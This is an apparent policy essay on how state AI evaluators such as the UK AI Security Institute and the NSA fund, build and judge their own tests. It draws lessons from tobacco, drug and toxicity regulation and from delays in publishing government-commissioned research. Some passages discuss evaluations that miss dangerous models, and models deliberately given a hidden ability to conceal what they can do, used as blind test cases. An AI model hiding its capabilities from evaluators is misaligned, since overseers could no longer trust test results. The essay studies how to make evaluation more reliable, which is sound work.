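The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* includes work on making evaluations more accurate, and it admits that AISI's tests of whether AI models help with crime had so far covered only text and single exchanges. A study of whether AISI softens its findings to keep companies cooperative seems much less likely to be funded. It matches no priority area, would need a sponsor from among the people it studies, and would depend on confidential records. AISI could reasonably answer that such an inquiry is a job for Parliament, and it may never have received such a proposal.

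The agenda also states that AISI cannot publish the full scope of its research objectives because the work is sensitive. Some secrecy is unavoidable in research on weapons and cyberattacks, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether AISI has neglected a question or is studying it in private.

### What the 2025 change of focus did

When AISI changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025, the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and closer ties to the defence ministry's laboratory.

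Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, gave the reasons in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. He wrote that the new name better reflected AISI's work on serious risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse, and that other parts of the department were dealing with bias. On the same day Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that these were the priorities the team had "always focussed on". This seems to contradict what the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said when the institute launched in 2023, which was that it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

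Sunak's words appear in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, which also reported the critics' case. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, feared that a range of harms would go unaddressed and saw no clear plan to tackle them elsewhere. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethical considerations. Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, welcomed scrutiny of military AI but warned that superficial checks made in the name of security could clear systems before they were ready. She wanted evaluation kept apart from industry partnerships. The government statement that announced the new name, reproduced in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), also announced a partnership with Anthropic.

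The effect on funded topics is harder to establish than the dispute suggests. Before the change, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects and focus areas* (2024) invited work on how society deploys AI and let applicants propose their own problems. The 20 winning projects included AI risk training for union workers, the use of AI agents in judicial decisions, and the privacy of people near wearable cameras and sensors. None of the project titles mentions bias or discrimination. That might support Kyle's claim that bias was never central, but AISI announced the winners under its new name, so the new focus may have influenced its final choice.

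The Challenge Fund, which came after the change, focused on misuse, critical systems and human oversight of AI. AISI's research agenda still lists societal resilience and human influence among its six risk domains. It therefore still covers social harms that involve manipulation or large-scale disruption, but no longer bias.

Much of this looks like legitimate priority-setting. An elected minister made the choice in public, explained it to Parliament and named the programmes that would cover what AISI dropped. The weakness is that one of those programmes was small. *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), published by Kyle's former department, DSIT, records that the scheme began in 2023 and provided just over £465,000, less than a tenth of the Challenge Fund's budget. Kyle also pointed to the department's work on AI assurance, but research that is moved from a well-funded programme to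 a small one can still go undone.

The UK government promised in *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* that the new research "will increase public confidence in the technology" and drive up its adoption. But good research might lower confidence, and should do so if it finds, for example, that AI is not yet fit to run parts of the power grid. Ministers announced the benefit before anyone had done the research, which gives applicants a hint about which answers would be welcome.

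### Tobacco research in the United States

One remedy is to let the regulator set the research questions and have a different body choose which proposals to fund. The US does this for tobacco research. A 2009 law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over the manufacture, marketing and distribution of tobacco products, and industry fees pay for the work. The R Street Institute's *Impact of Missing Science on FDA-CTP Decisions* puts the fees that the FDA's tobacco centre collected and spent on all its activities between 2009 and 2023 at $8 billion.

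For research grants, FDA supplies the money and sets the priorities, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, runs the competition. FDA's *Tobacco Regulatory Science Research Program* describes a procedure in which outside experts score each application for scientific merit, advisory councils consider whether it serves NIH's mission, and the directors of NIH's institutes make the final decision. FDA staff who will later write tobacco rules therefore don't choose the winning teams. The separation is limited, because both agencies belong to the same government department.

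The programme's main investment is a set of university research centres. In September 2013, FDA and NIH awarded 14 centres up to $53 million for their first year and planned to spend more than $273 million over five years (Myers, 2013, *New FDA-NIH Tobacco Research Initiative Is Critical Investment*). NIH's reviewers judged the merit of the bids, but Spectroscopy's *FDA and NIH Create First-of-Kind Tobacco Centers of Regulatory Science* reported that selection also depended on available funds and relevance to the programme's priorities. The number of centres fell to nine in 2018 and seven in 2023 (Rutgers, *Tobacco Center of Regulatory Science (TCORS)*). The current round is worth about $140 million for fiscal 2023 to 2027 (FDA, *Tobacco Centers of Regulatory Science (TCORS)*). In July 2026, NIH announced plans for another round.

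FDA (2023) counted over 600 projects and about 3,600 publications from the programme between fiscal 2010 and 2022. More than 60 per cent of the projects went through NIH. Others went through partners such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the contractor RTI International, so NIH's peer review covered only part of the research FDA paid for.

Publication counts don't show whether the research improved any rule. R Street, a think tank critical of the tobacco centre, observes that estimated deaths from smoking were no lower in 2022 than in 2009. But smoking kills people decades after they start, so deaths in 2022 are a poor measure of research that began around 2010.

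The remedy's main weakness is in the eligibility rules. Every aim of a project must fall within FDA's legal powers. NIH's *FAQs* list excluded topics, including tobacco taxes, indoor smoking bans, services that help people quit, and cutting nicotine to zero. NIH staff withdraw proposals outside these limits before peer review, so the independent experts never see them.

The rules do let researchers apply for funding to study how FDA's own regulations affect consumers, and they could find that a regulation failed, but they can't use the money to study whether a tax would have worked better. FDA has a respectable reason for this limit, since it cannot set taxes, but the resulting evidence about tobacco policy leaves out one of the obvious alternatives.

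FDA can narrow the choice further within its powers. For a 2025–26 call aimed at new investigators, with budgets of up to $75,000 a year in direct costs, applicants had to address a subtopic on a published list. NIH told them that a study of e-cigarettes and lung cancer in people would not qualify, nor would one on e-cigarettes and memory. There may be a sound scientific reason for excluding the lung cancer study, because the disease develops slowly and a small grant would not pay for much research. NIH also invited researchers with excluded ideas to ask about its other funding calls.

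Several NIH institutes have long funded tobacco research as part of their own missions, so they may still fund work on a question that FDA can't. A funder's control over the research agenda does less damage when researchers can apply to other funders.

NIH's own independence also has limits. A March presentation by NIDA (2026), the NIH institute for research on drug abuse, listed recent changes at NIH, including centralised peer review and authority to end an award that no longer serves "agency priorities". A project chosen for its scientific merit can therefore lose its funding when the priorities change.

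### Italy's levy on drug promotion

In 2005 the Italian Medicines Agency (AIFA) began funding studies that drug companies have little reason to run, such as tests of cheap old drugs and comparisons of rival products. The money comes from a national fund into which companies must pay 5 per cent of what they spend each year on promotion. AIFA's *Independent clinical research* describes the agency as the first medicines regulator in Europe to make public research one of its official aims.

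AIFA issued the calls and signed the contracts with researchers' institutions itself, rather than handing the programme to a separate body as FDA did. The programme is therefore better evidence of what happens when a regulator deliberately funds neglected questions than when it lets others choose which proposals to fund.

The best record of results covers rare diseases. *Italian program for independent research on drugs* (Traversa, Masiero and colleagues, 2016) followed the 62 projects that started after the 2005–2007 calls. AIFA had approved 64, for €13.7 million. By November 2015, researchers had published results from 39 of the 62, and the median time from contract to publication was 74 months. Of the 39 papers, four reported potential breakthroughs, six confirmed an existing treatment and six found against one. The other 23 offered early evidence that needed further trials. Traversa and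 colleagues sorted the papers by the papers' own conclusions, so the count of breakthroughs may be too high.

At least one study led directly to a regulatory decision. After a trial of low-dose rituximab for a rare immune disorder linked to hepatitis C, AIFA let the national health service provide that dose to all patients with the condition.

Another project funded by AIFA shows why a regulator might hesitate to ask some research questions. Researchers compared two kinds of clotting factor in 251 patients with severe haemophilia. Patients on recombinant factor, which is made without human plasma, developed antibodies that block the treatment at nearly twice the rate of patients on plasma-derived factor (hazard ratio 1.87, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.18 to 2.97). The finding was awkward for the Italian health system, because recombinant products cost more and made up 80 per cent of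 use. Italy was spending about €200 million a year on clotting factor, and Traversa and colleagues calculated that switching to plasma-derived products could save more in a single year than AIFA had spent on all 62 projects.

The levy secured money but didn't oblige anyone to spend it on research, and the programme had trouble surviving. AIFA dropped the rare disease calls after 2007 and held only three more general calls, in 2008, 2010 and 2012. It did not finalise the last one until March 2016, when the programme was on hold. Traversa and colleagues suspected that scepticism about independent research and impatience with slow results had played a part.

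AIFA later revived the programme and controlled its topics more tightly. Proposals for the 2018 call had to fit a theme on the agency's list and could receive up to €1.5 million for a trial or €500,000 for an observational study, according to PRP Channel's *Al via il bando AIFA 2018*. AIFA reported that a more recent €20 million call, covering antimicrobial resistance and precision medicine, drew 107 proposals.

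### What the regulator still decides

If AISI handed the Challenge Fund's peer review to a research council, the reviewers could stop AISI from favouring a weak team that shared its views, but they couldn't add a question that AISI had left off the list. They would also inherit AISI's assumptions about method. For example, a call for better ways to test single models would bring in proposals for testing single models, and the reviewers would pick the best of those.

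Some changes would reduce the regulator's control over the questions while keeping it involved. AIFA let outsiders propose research areas in a survey open until 15 January 2025, although the agency still decided what to do with the answers. A funder could reserve part of each call for questions that its staff had not listed, and let the outside reviewers decide whether those questions are relevant. It could also publish a short reason for every proposal that staff reject as out of scope. Parliament and the public would then at least know if a dozen teams had asked to study the same excluded question. Taking the whole research budget away from the evaluator would go further.

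## Evaluating with methods the agency paid for

Agencies that pay for a test usually want to use it. This leads to self-review through several steps, each of which looks reasonable at the time.

Suppose a state evaluator gives a university team a grant to build a cyberattack benchmark. The pilot goes well, and the evaluator's testers adopt the benchmark. A year later they report that a new model cannot break into a defended company network, and the developer releases the model. Then an outside researcher gives the same model better software tools, and it breaks in. The researcher asks the evaluator whether the benchmark works. The people who know enough to answer also approved the grant, ran the test and signed the report.

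The evaluator has some discretion in explaining a low score, because every score depends on both the model and the test. The model may be weak, or the test may have failed to bring out what the model can do. The evaluator has to correct its report only in the second case. It can also reply, often truthfully, that the researcher's tools didn't exist when it ran the test.

Self-review is a good first check because the people who built a test know where it is likely to fail. But if no one else reviews the test, the agency may keep a flawed method or neglect rival methods, and everyone who adopts the agency's tool may make the same mistake.

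### Failing methods and neglected rivals

Even an agency with nothing to hide has a good reason to keep a mediocre test. Scores from a new benchmark aren't comparable with the old ones, so by switching the agency would lose its record of how fast models have improved. But an official who is protecting a reputation can give the same reason.

An agency can make the two easier to tell apart by deciding, before it first uses the test, what would count as the test failing. It might promise to withdraw a benchmark if rewording the instructions moved scores by more than ten percentage points, or if a model that looked harmless on it later carried out a real intrusion. If the agency still kept the benchmark, outsiders could at least see that it had broken its own rule.

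Rival methods can go unused without anyone deciding against them. The agency's own test is already running, its grant holders build on that test, and a proper comparison with someone else's takes weeks of staff time. If nobody tries the other methods, they have no record of success to justify using them.

Even an agency that compares tests may use its own as the standard, which penalises any rival test that is better. Suppose that 100 models can carry out a certain attack and the agency's test detects 80 of them, while a perfect rival test detects all 100. If the agency treats its own results as correct, it will count the 20 extra detections as false alarms. A test that copied the agency's, including its errors, would get a perfect score. To compare tests fairly, the agency needs a separate way to know which models are dangerous, such as using models that researchers have trained to have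 a hidden ability.

### Errors that several tests share

Evaluators often run several tests, hoping that one will catch what another misses. This works better when the tests fail for different reasons.

Suppose that three tests each miss a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, a miss by one test makes a miss by another no more likely, and the chance that all three miss is

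0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent.

Now suppose that all three tests run on the same software, and that a flaw in it defeats all of them 10 per cent of the time. Each test still misses 20 per cent of the time overall, so other errors have to make up the difference. Those errors matter only in the 90 per cent of cases where the flaw doesn't strike. If a test misses with probability *p* in those cases, then

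0.1 + 0.9*p* = 0.2, so *p* = 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 1/9, or about 11.1 per cent.

If these remaining errors are independent of each other, the chance that all three tests miss is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ = 0.1 + 0.0012 = 0.1012, or about 10.1 per cent.

That is almost 13 times the figure for independent tests, and running more tests on the same software barely reduces it.

| Number of tests | All miss, if errors are independent | All miss, with the shared flaw |
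|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.01% |

A fourth test that doesn't use the software helps much more. If it also misses 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all four miss falls to about 2 per cent (0.1012 × 0.2). Even if it missed half of all dangerous models, the chance would fall to about 5 per cent, while no test that runs on the flawed software can bring it below 10 per cent.

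Each test misses 20 per cent of the time with or without the shared flaw, so the flaw doesn't show up in any single test's record. To find it, evaluators have to run the tests on the same set of models known to be dangerous and count how often the tests fail together. With 100 such models, two independent tests would both miss about 4, while two tests with the shared flaw would both miss about 11. Building 100 such models would be expensive, so evaluators may be tempted to assume independence. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, observe that simpler models of cyber risk often treat variables as independent or only weakly related. More elaborate models can represent the dependence, but they need probabilities that experts find hard to estimate well.

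Three evaluators who use the same flawed software will share its errors whether or not its developer has a conflict of interest. Public money matters here mainly because it can make a tool free and give it official standing, so more people adopt it.

### Inspect

AISI maintains Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations. Inspect gives a model tasks, lets it use tools such as a command line, records what it does and scores the results. Users can write their own tasks or use ready-made ones. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the US. They think Inspect could become the standard for public bodies, non-profits, testing firms and AI companies.

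A common, open framework has advantages over a secret in-house tool. If British and American evaluators used different software and got different scores for the same model, they could spend weeks working out whether the software caused the difference. New testing firms also don't have to write their own framework. And because the code is open, a university team, or a developer unhappy with its score, can read it, rerun the evaluation and point out mistakes.

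Faults in open code can still go unnoticed unless someone competent checks it. OpenSSL, a free encryption library that much of the web relied on, contained the serious Heartbleed flaw for about two years before researchers found it in 2014. AI companies are unlikely to report a fault in Inspect that makes their own models look better than they are.

The more of their methods evaluators have in common, the more errors they share. Two institutes that use Inspect with their own tasks and scoring rules share only the software. If they also download the same tasks and scoring rules, they are close to running one test twice. For example, a task might require a model to steal a password, and the scoring rule might accept the password in only one format. A model that steals the password but writes it in another format would fail at every institute using that task and rule, and their agreement would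 look like confirmation. Joint reports would be easier to judge if they listed which components the participants had shared.

AISI also has a stake in Inspect's popularity. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count the spread of AISI's in-house tools among its successes, and they argue that making Inspect the standard would give British firms an advantage and AISI a lasting role in shaping the field. That is sensible industrial policy, but it would give the British government a commercial as well as a reputational reason to defend the tool.

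AISI could reduce the problem by paying outsiders to look for faults in Inspect. Better still, the institutes that use Inspect could keep at least one evaluation in each major risk area that runs on another framework. That evaluation needn't be very good, and the institutes could still compare their Inspect results with one another.

### Federal grants for trials of rare-disease treatments

Since 1983, the FDA has paid for clinical trials of products that it may later have to judge. Congress wanted more treatments for rare diseases, which US law defines as those affecting fewer than 200,000 people in the country. Companies often neglect these "orphan" diseases because so few patients would buy a drug for them.

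FDA's Office of Orphan Products Development runs the grants, and separate review divisions assess whether products are safe and effective enough to sell. Under the rules in FDA's *Clinical Studies of Orphan Products Addressing Unmet Needs of Rare Diseases* (2025), a panel of subject experts scores each application, and the head of FDA or a delegate makes the final decision. Grants pay up to $650,000 a year for four years, or $900,000 a year if the trial has an innovative design. FDA's *Orphan Products Grants Awarded* records 66 applications for trial grants in fiscal 2026 and six awards, worth about $16.5 million over four years.

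Different FDA offices award research grants and evaluate the results, but there is no real firewall, meaning rules that keep the two groups of staff apart. Applicants must send their trial plan to the relevant review division at least 30 days before the grant deadline. The grants office may then ask the division whether the trial would produce data that could support approval. According to FDA's *FAQs for Orphan Products Grant Applicants*, grant recipients who want to change the plan later must ask both the grants office and the division. The staff who judge the results may therefore have already approved of the design.

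FDA has a good reason to involve its reviewers in designing the trials it funds. Few patients have a given rare disease, and a trial that measured the wrong thing would waste their participation. Reviewers also discuss trial designs with companies that get no grant, so they would often be somewhat committed to a design even without FDA funding.

FDA credits the programme with helping more than 85 products reach the market. *FDA orphan products clinical trial grants* (Miller, Mueller and colleagues, 2020) examines the 85 grants awarded in fiscal 2007 to 2011. Nine of these grants, or 11 per cent, had supported an approval by December 2019, for seven drugs and two devices. Approval came an average of seven years after funding. Researchers had completed 66 of the funded studies, 46 with positive findings, 9 with negative and 11 with inconclusive. The other 19 had stopped early, for reasons such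 as too few patients.

The grants office produced this assessment of its own program, and the project officers who oversee the grants classified the findings. Miller and colleagues called the approval rate "very successful" and contrasted the seven-year average with the 15 years or more that a drug can take to get through all three phases of trials. But all nine approvals came from grants for Phase 2 or Phase 3 trials, so the seven years leave out Phase 1. Their definition of success was also generous, because a grant counted if FDA had approved the product for the disease in question, even if the approval rested mainly on other trials.

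To their credit, Miller and colleagues also reported that more than 75 per cent of the completed Phase 1 and Phase 2 studies had positive findings, but only 47 per cent of those in Phase 3, where trials tend to have stricter measures of success.

These figures don't show whether FDA is more lenient with products it has paid to test. Showing that would require comparing them with unfunded rare-disease products at the same stage of development, which Miller and colleagues didn't attempt. Outsiders would have had trouble doing so because FDA's searchable list of over 700 grants left out the grant amounts and trial identifiers. Knowledge Ecology International's *Freedom of Information Act Request Related to FDA Orphan Products Grant Program* (2025) sought both for that reason.

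The FDA's stake in any one trial is probably small. If a drug fails, the agency loses a few million dollars, and its findings about other drugs are unaffected. By contrast, an AI evaluator whose benchmark fails may have to revisit its findings on every model it tested.

FDA has a closer equivalent to a benchmark in its natural history grants, which pay researchers to follow patients and learn how a disease develops. It made seven awards in fiscal 2026, worth about $13.9 million over four years. Several will develop outcome measures or biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease) for future trials. One, at the University of Pennsylvania, is meant to validate biomarkers for Castleman disease, a rare disorder of the lymph nodes. If a company later uses those biomarkers to show that its drug works, FDA will have to decide whether to accept evidence based on measures it paid to validate.

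### How toxicity tests gain acceptance

Regulators of chemicals face the yardstick problem all the time, and they have a formal procedure for it. In the US, the Interagency Coordinating Committee on the Validation of Alternative Methods (ICCVAM) assesses new toxicity tests, especially ones that use fewer animals or none. Internationally, the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, publishes test guidelines. A chemical company that follows one, under the OECD's rules on laboratory practice, can use the same results in every member country. A new test typically goes through these steps:

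1. The developers write down the exact procedure, what the test is for and which kinds of chemical it suits.
2. They repeat the test to see whether they get the same result each time, and laboratories that had no part in developing it try it too.
3. The laboratories test coded samples without knowing which are toxic, and the organisers compare the results with what is already known about those chemicals.
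4. An independent panel reviews the data.
5. ICCVAM makes a recommendation, and each federal regulator has 180 days to respond. For an OECD guideline, member countries comment on drafts until they agree.

The whole process can take more than a decade. In the 1980s, for example, researchers introduced the local lymph node assay, which uses mice to predict whether a chemical will cause skin allergies. An ICCVAM panel reviewed it in 1998, US regulators accepted it the following year, and the OECD adopted a guideline in 2002. The formal American review was fairly quick. Most of the time went on building evidence beforehand and getting countries to agree afterwards.

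AI evaluators can't wait ten years to validate a test for models that may be out of date within a year, but they could still use the coded samples. An institute could send several teams the same set of models without telling them which ones had been deliberately given the ability to hide what they can do. This might take weeks, and the institute could repeat it whenever models changed enough to cast doubt on the old result.

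The procedure is not fully independent, because some of the federal agencies that belong to ICCVAM, such as the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Institutes of Health, also pay for the development of new tests. Expert reviewers may also hold grants from the agencies. Much of the protection comes from the blind testing in several laboratories, which makes it harder for anyone to favour a test.

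Toxicologists also have decades of evidence about which chemicals harm people, while AI evaluators have far fewer known cases. For many effects, though, toxicologists have to judge new tests against imperfect animal tests, which puts a better test at a disadvantage. The OECD's system has the same trade-off as Inspect. A common guideline prevents much duplicate testing, but every country that relies on it shares its mistakes.

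### Executive Order 14409

US policy on the most capable AI models gives the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spying and code-breaking agency, a large part in both writing a test and ruling on the results. President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409) on 2 June 2026. It directs the Departments of the Treasury, Homeland Security and War to develop a classified process for benchmarking the hacking abilities of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Department of War acts through the NSA director, who then decides which models meet the threshold after consulting other officials.

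The NSA director shares the job of setting the standard and has the final word only on individual models. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, reads the order the same way. Still, when three departments jointly approve one benchmark, any flaw in it affects them all.

Once the director designates a model, the government asks its developer for access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer can refuse, and the order rules out any compulsory licence. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models ten days after the order, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a fierce critic of this administration,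 but the sequence of events suggests that developers would find it hard to refuse. A mistaken designation could therefore harm a company more than one would expect under a voluntary scheme.

The companies may also be unable to show that a designation was a mistake. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, who objected that the NSA uses "a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest". The order says only that agencies should share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The terms of the voluntary framework were also still secret on 13 October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.)

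Some secrecy makes sense because developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published benchmark, and its tasks might reveal which software weaknesses the NSA knows about. But developers can't look for faults in a test they can't see, so the NSA loses the most dependable outside check on its alarming findings.

The NSA also wants to use the models it judges. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) quotes the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, as saying "We want access to all the models". The agency has reportedly been trying out a version of Mythos, partly to see how well it finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A lower threshold would give the government early access to more models, so the NSA has an incentive to push for one, though there is no public evidence that it has. The order calls for restrictions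 on how the government uses its early access, but nobody outside can check them while the framework is secret.

#### The Federation of American Scientists' proposal

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a memo by Mingyan Liu, criticises the order for giving the NSA director a role in both setting the standard and applying it, with no qualified outsiders to catch errors. The director might designate a harmless model, which would delay its developer for no benefit, or miss a dangerous one. Liu adds that developers have less reason to take part if they can't tell whether the government treats them all alike.

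The memo proposes that federally funded research and development centres, which are usually run by universities or non-profit organisations, do the testing. The four candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The agencies would still write the benchmark. The Pentagon would then assign a model to a centre, which would test it in a secure facility, keep full logs and report whether the model exceeded the threshold, fell short of it or had an undetermined result. The NSA director would make the final decision after receiving the report.

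The Federation of American Scientists estimates the cost at roughly $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year afterwards, initially for about 15 to 30 evaluations a year. Even the lowest first-year figure is three times the maximum Congress allowed CAISI from its fiscal 2026 appropriation. The memo passes over CAISI because it has a small budget and isn't a national security agency.

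The proposal would improve on the present arrangement. The centres have staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. A director who overruled a centre's finding would also leave a written record.

The obvious objection is that the centres depend on the government instead. The memo acknowledges that all four are sponsored by agencies with duties under the order, and that they are "not perfectly insulated". But it claims that they have no stake in the outcome because developers don't fund them, which only makes them independent of the developers. A laboratory that told the Pentagon that a Pentagon benchmark was worthless would be criticising the customer it relies on for next year's funding.

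A larger problem is that the centres would test models against the benchmark but would not be asked to judge the benchmark itself, so they could apply a bad one flawlessly. Having the centres run the tests would reassure a company that suspected the NSA of favouring a competitor, but the agencies would still be judging their own benchmark. The memo's precedent is FedRAMP, the government's security approval scheme for cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service and officials make the decision. But FedRAMP's requirements are public, so companies and independent experts can criticise them. The NSA's benchmark has no such critics, so the centres would have to assess it as well as test models against it.

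The government could ask a centre to check the benchmark without declassifying anything. It could give the centre models whose hacking abilities are already known, ask which of them the benchmark misses, and send the answer to the NSA and the congressional intelligence committees. It could also choose a centre whose sponsor didn't help write the benchmark. The Department of Energy, for example, funds national laboratories with cleared staff and secure computers, and the order doesn't name it among the benchmark's authors. An Energy laboratory would still answer to the same president, so it would be better protected against the NSA's attachment to its own test than against pressure from the White House.

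## Control over data and publication

An agency can only guess whether results will be welcome when it awards a grant, but it knows once the researchers submit a draft report. Any power it still has at that point lets it treat welcome and unwelcome results differently.

Suppose a state evaluator pays for an uplift study, and the draft reports that novices who used the model did far better than novices who had only the internet. A minister has just praised the model's developer. Depending on the contract, the evaluator could:

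- refuse permission to publish
- hold the report back until the minister has decided what to do about the model
- press the researchers to change "a large uplift" to "some uplift in laboratory conditions"
- keep the participants' scores, so that nobody else can redo the calculation
- give the follow-up study to a different team.

An agency can drop a team without any clause in the contract, and researchers who fear this may soften a draft before anyone asks.

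A grant helps determine which studies are done, but control over data and publication affects findings more directly because it determines what readers learn from a completed study. Selective publication can also create a false record even when every researcher is honest. Suppose an agency pays for ten studies of whether its benchmark predicts real attacks, and six find that it does while four find that it doesn't. Anyone who reads all ten will have doubts about the benchmark. If the agency withholds the four, readers will see only the six studies that support it.

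### Pressure on contract researchers

For *Evaluation under contract*, staff and undergraduates at the London School of Economics, who published as the LSE GV314 Group, asked British academics how government clients had treated them. In autumn 2011 the group collected 215 reports on government-commissioned research that it found online. It emailed the academic authors, along with other academics whose university web pages mentioned such work. Of the 357 people it reached, 204 (57 per cent) replied.

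About half the respondents (52 per cent) said the client had asked for substantial changes to their latest draft, meaning changes to the interpretation of the findings or the weight given to them. Of those, 74 per cent reached a compromise, 20 per cent made the changes and 5 per cent refused. One team described an official who demanded, against its advice, a set of figures that he expected to make the programme look good. When they didn't, he wanted them removed from the report. The researcher refused, and officials then emailed and phoned four or five times a day until the figures came out of the executive summary, the part a busy minister is most likely to read.

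But the group found little sign that this pressure from officials made reports more supportive of the policy. Among researchers whose clients asked for no changes, 46 per cent described their report as broadly supportive, compared with 52 per cent of those who compromised. Only 2 of the 13 reports whose authors gave in were supportive, probably because officials ask for changes when a draft is critical and most of the criticism stays in the final report.

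Support for the policy was most strongly linked to who had set the research questions. Of the reports where researchers set the questions alone, 23 per cent supported the policy, compared with 50 per cent where government set them and 57 per cent where the two worked together. This suggests that control over the questions matters more than control over the draft. However, the group found most of its respondents through published reports, so the survey would largely miss studies that departments had suppressed. Departments may also write detailed questions for the programmes they already expect to succeed.

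The survey has other limits. The group got no replies when it first approached commercial researchers, so it surveyed only academics, and it couldn't compare departments without risking respondents' anonymity. Academics also have a reputation to protect and may exaggerate how firmly they resisted.

The group attributes some of that resistance to research managers inside departments, who often defend a study against colleagues responsible for the policy. An AI evaluator may lack this protection if the technical staff who manage a grant also plan to use the resulting test, because they would then have a policy of their own to defend.

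### The Sedley inquiry

Sedley (2016), a retired Court of Appeal judge, investigated delays in publishing research that UK government departments had commissioned from outsiders. He wrote his report, *Missing Evidence*, for Sense about Science, a charity that promotes the public use of evidence and of which he was a trustee. He found no recent evidence that departments had suppressed research indefinitely, but good evidence that they had delayed it.

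He couldn't say how often, because many departments didn't know what they had paid for. His team sent freedom of information requests to 24 ministerial departments, and only four supplied a full list of their studies. Ten replied that it would cost too much to find out. The defence ministry's laboratory said it might need 160 working days.

Sedley therefore relied on nine cases, mostly from press reports, which show how delay happens but not how common it is. In one, the environment department, Defra, commissioned a review of why more people were using food banks. A steering committee of officials approved the report in June 2013. In July a welfare minister argued that use had grown because there were more food banks, and denied a link with the government's benefit changes. The report, which Defra did not publish until February 2014, identified financial crises, often related to changes in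 benefits, as an important cause. Defra blamed the delay on its review process, but the researchers said the initial peer review had been positive. Their contract appears to have let the department block publication without giving a reason.

Researchers sometimes agree to delay publication. In 2013 a team at the University of Sheffield estimated that a minimum alcohol price of 45p a unit would prevent about 625 deaths a year after ten years, while a ban on selling alcohol below cost would prevent about 15. The government released the study on the day it chose the ban. The researchers said nobody had stopped them from publishing, because they had agreed from the start to wait for the government's announcement. The public still had no chance to discuss the figures before ministers decided.

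In another case, the Home Office asked a University of Bristol team whether raising the minimum age for a marriage visa from 18 to 21 would deter forced marriages. The team advised against the change, and the home secretary declined to publish the report, citing reviewers' criticisms of the first draft. The researchers revised the report and published it independently in August 2007. The government raised the age anyway, and in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against the change because ministers lacked robust evidence that it would deter forced marriages.

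Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government, who had contributed to the inquiry, summed up its findings in the title of her comment, *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy*. Her summary is probably fair to most departments, but poor records also protect the few officials who do delay a report on purpose, because nobody can tell whether a missing study was withheld or lost.

Sedley's main recommendation was a public register of all research that government commissions from outsiders, listing each study's methods, expected outcomes and publication timetable. He also wanted every research contract to promise prompt publication, and departments to explain why when they rejected the evidence. The economist Jonathan Portes warned the inquiry that ministers would commission less research, or none, if they could no longer control publication. Sedley replied that Defra already tracked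 its studies in public and still commissioned plenty. Portes preferred to give the commissioning to independent evaluation offices that report to parliamentary committees, but Sedley thought such an overhaul unlikely.

Ministers were slow to support the register. When Baroness O'Neill asked about it in the House of Lords a year later, the government's spokesman answered that departments could already publish their research (Hansard, 2017). That was true, but it didn't address Sedley's complaint that nobody could tell when departments hadn't published.

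### Fera's bumblebees

Defra was also involved in a dispute over research by one of its own agencies, the Food and Environment Research Agency (Fera). In 2012 researchers at Stirling University reported that bumblebee colonies exposed for two weeks to imidacloprid, a neonicotinoid insecticide, produced 85 per cent fewer queens, which start the next year's colonies. But the Stirling bees were confined and had to eat the treated food, so Fera repeated the test with bees that could fly freely.

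*Neonicotinoids impact bumblebee colony fitness in the field* (Goulson, 2015) describes how Fera placed 20 young bumblebee colonies beside each of three fields of oilseed rape. One field grew from seed coated with the neonicotinoid imidacloprid, one from seed coated with another neonicotinoid, clothianidin, and the third, the control, from seed with neither. Bumblebees can forage more than a kilometre from their nests, and the control colonies contained thiamethoxam, a third neonicotinoid that wasn't part of the experiment. The imidacloprid colonies were also smaller at the start, and Fera put them out two weeks after the others.

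Because the comparison between fields was spoiled, Fera's scientists measured the pesticide in each colony's nectar and pollen and checked whether colonies with more of it did worse. Many samples contained too little to detect. The scientists gave each of these a random value between zero and the detection limit, repeated the analysis 1,000 times and counted how often the link was statistically significant. The link between clothianidin in nectar and the number of queens was significant every time. This meant that the result didn't depend on the random values, but the runs weren't independent confirmations because they all used the same 60 colonies.

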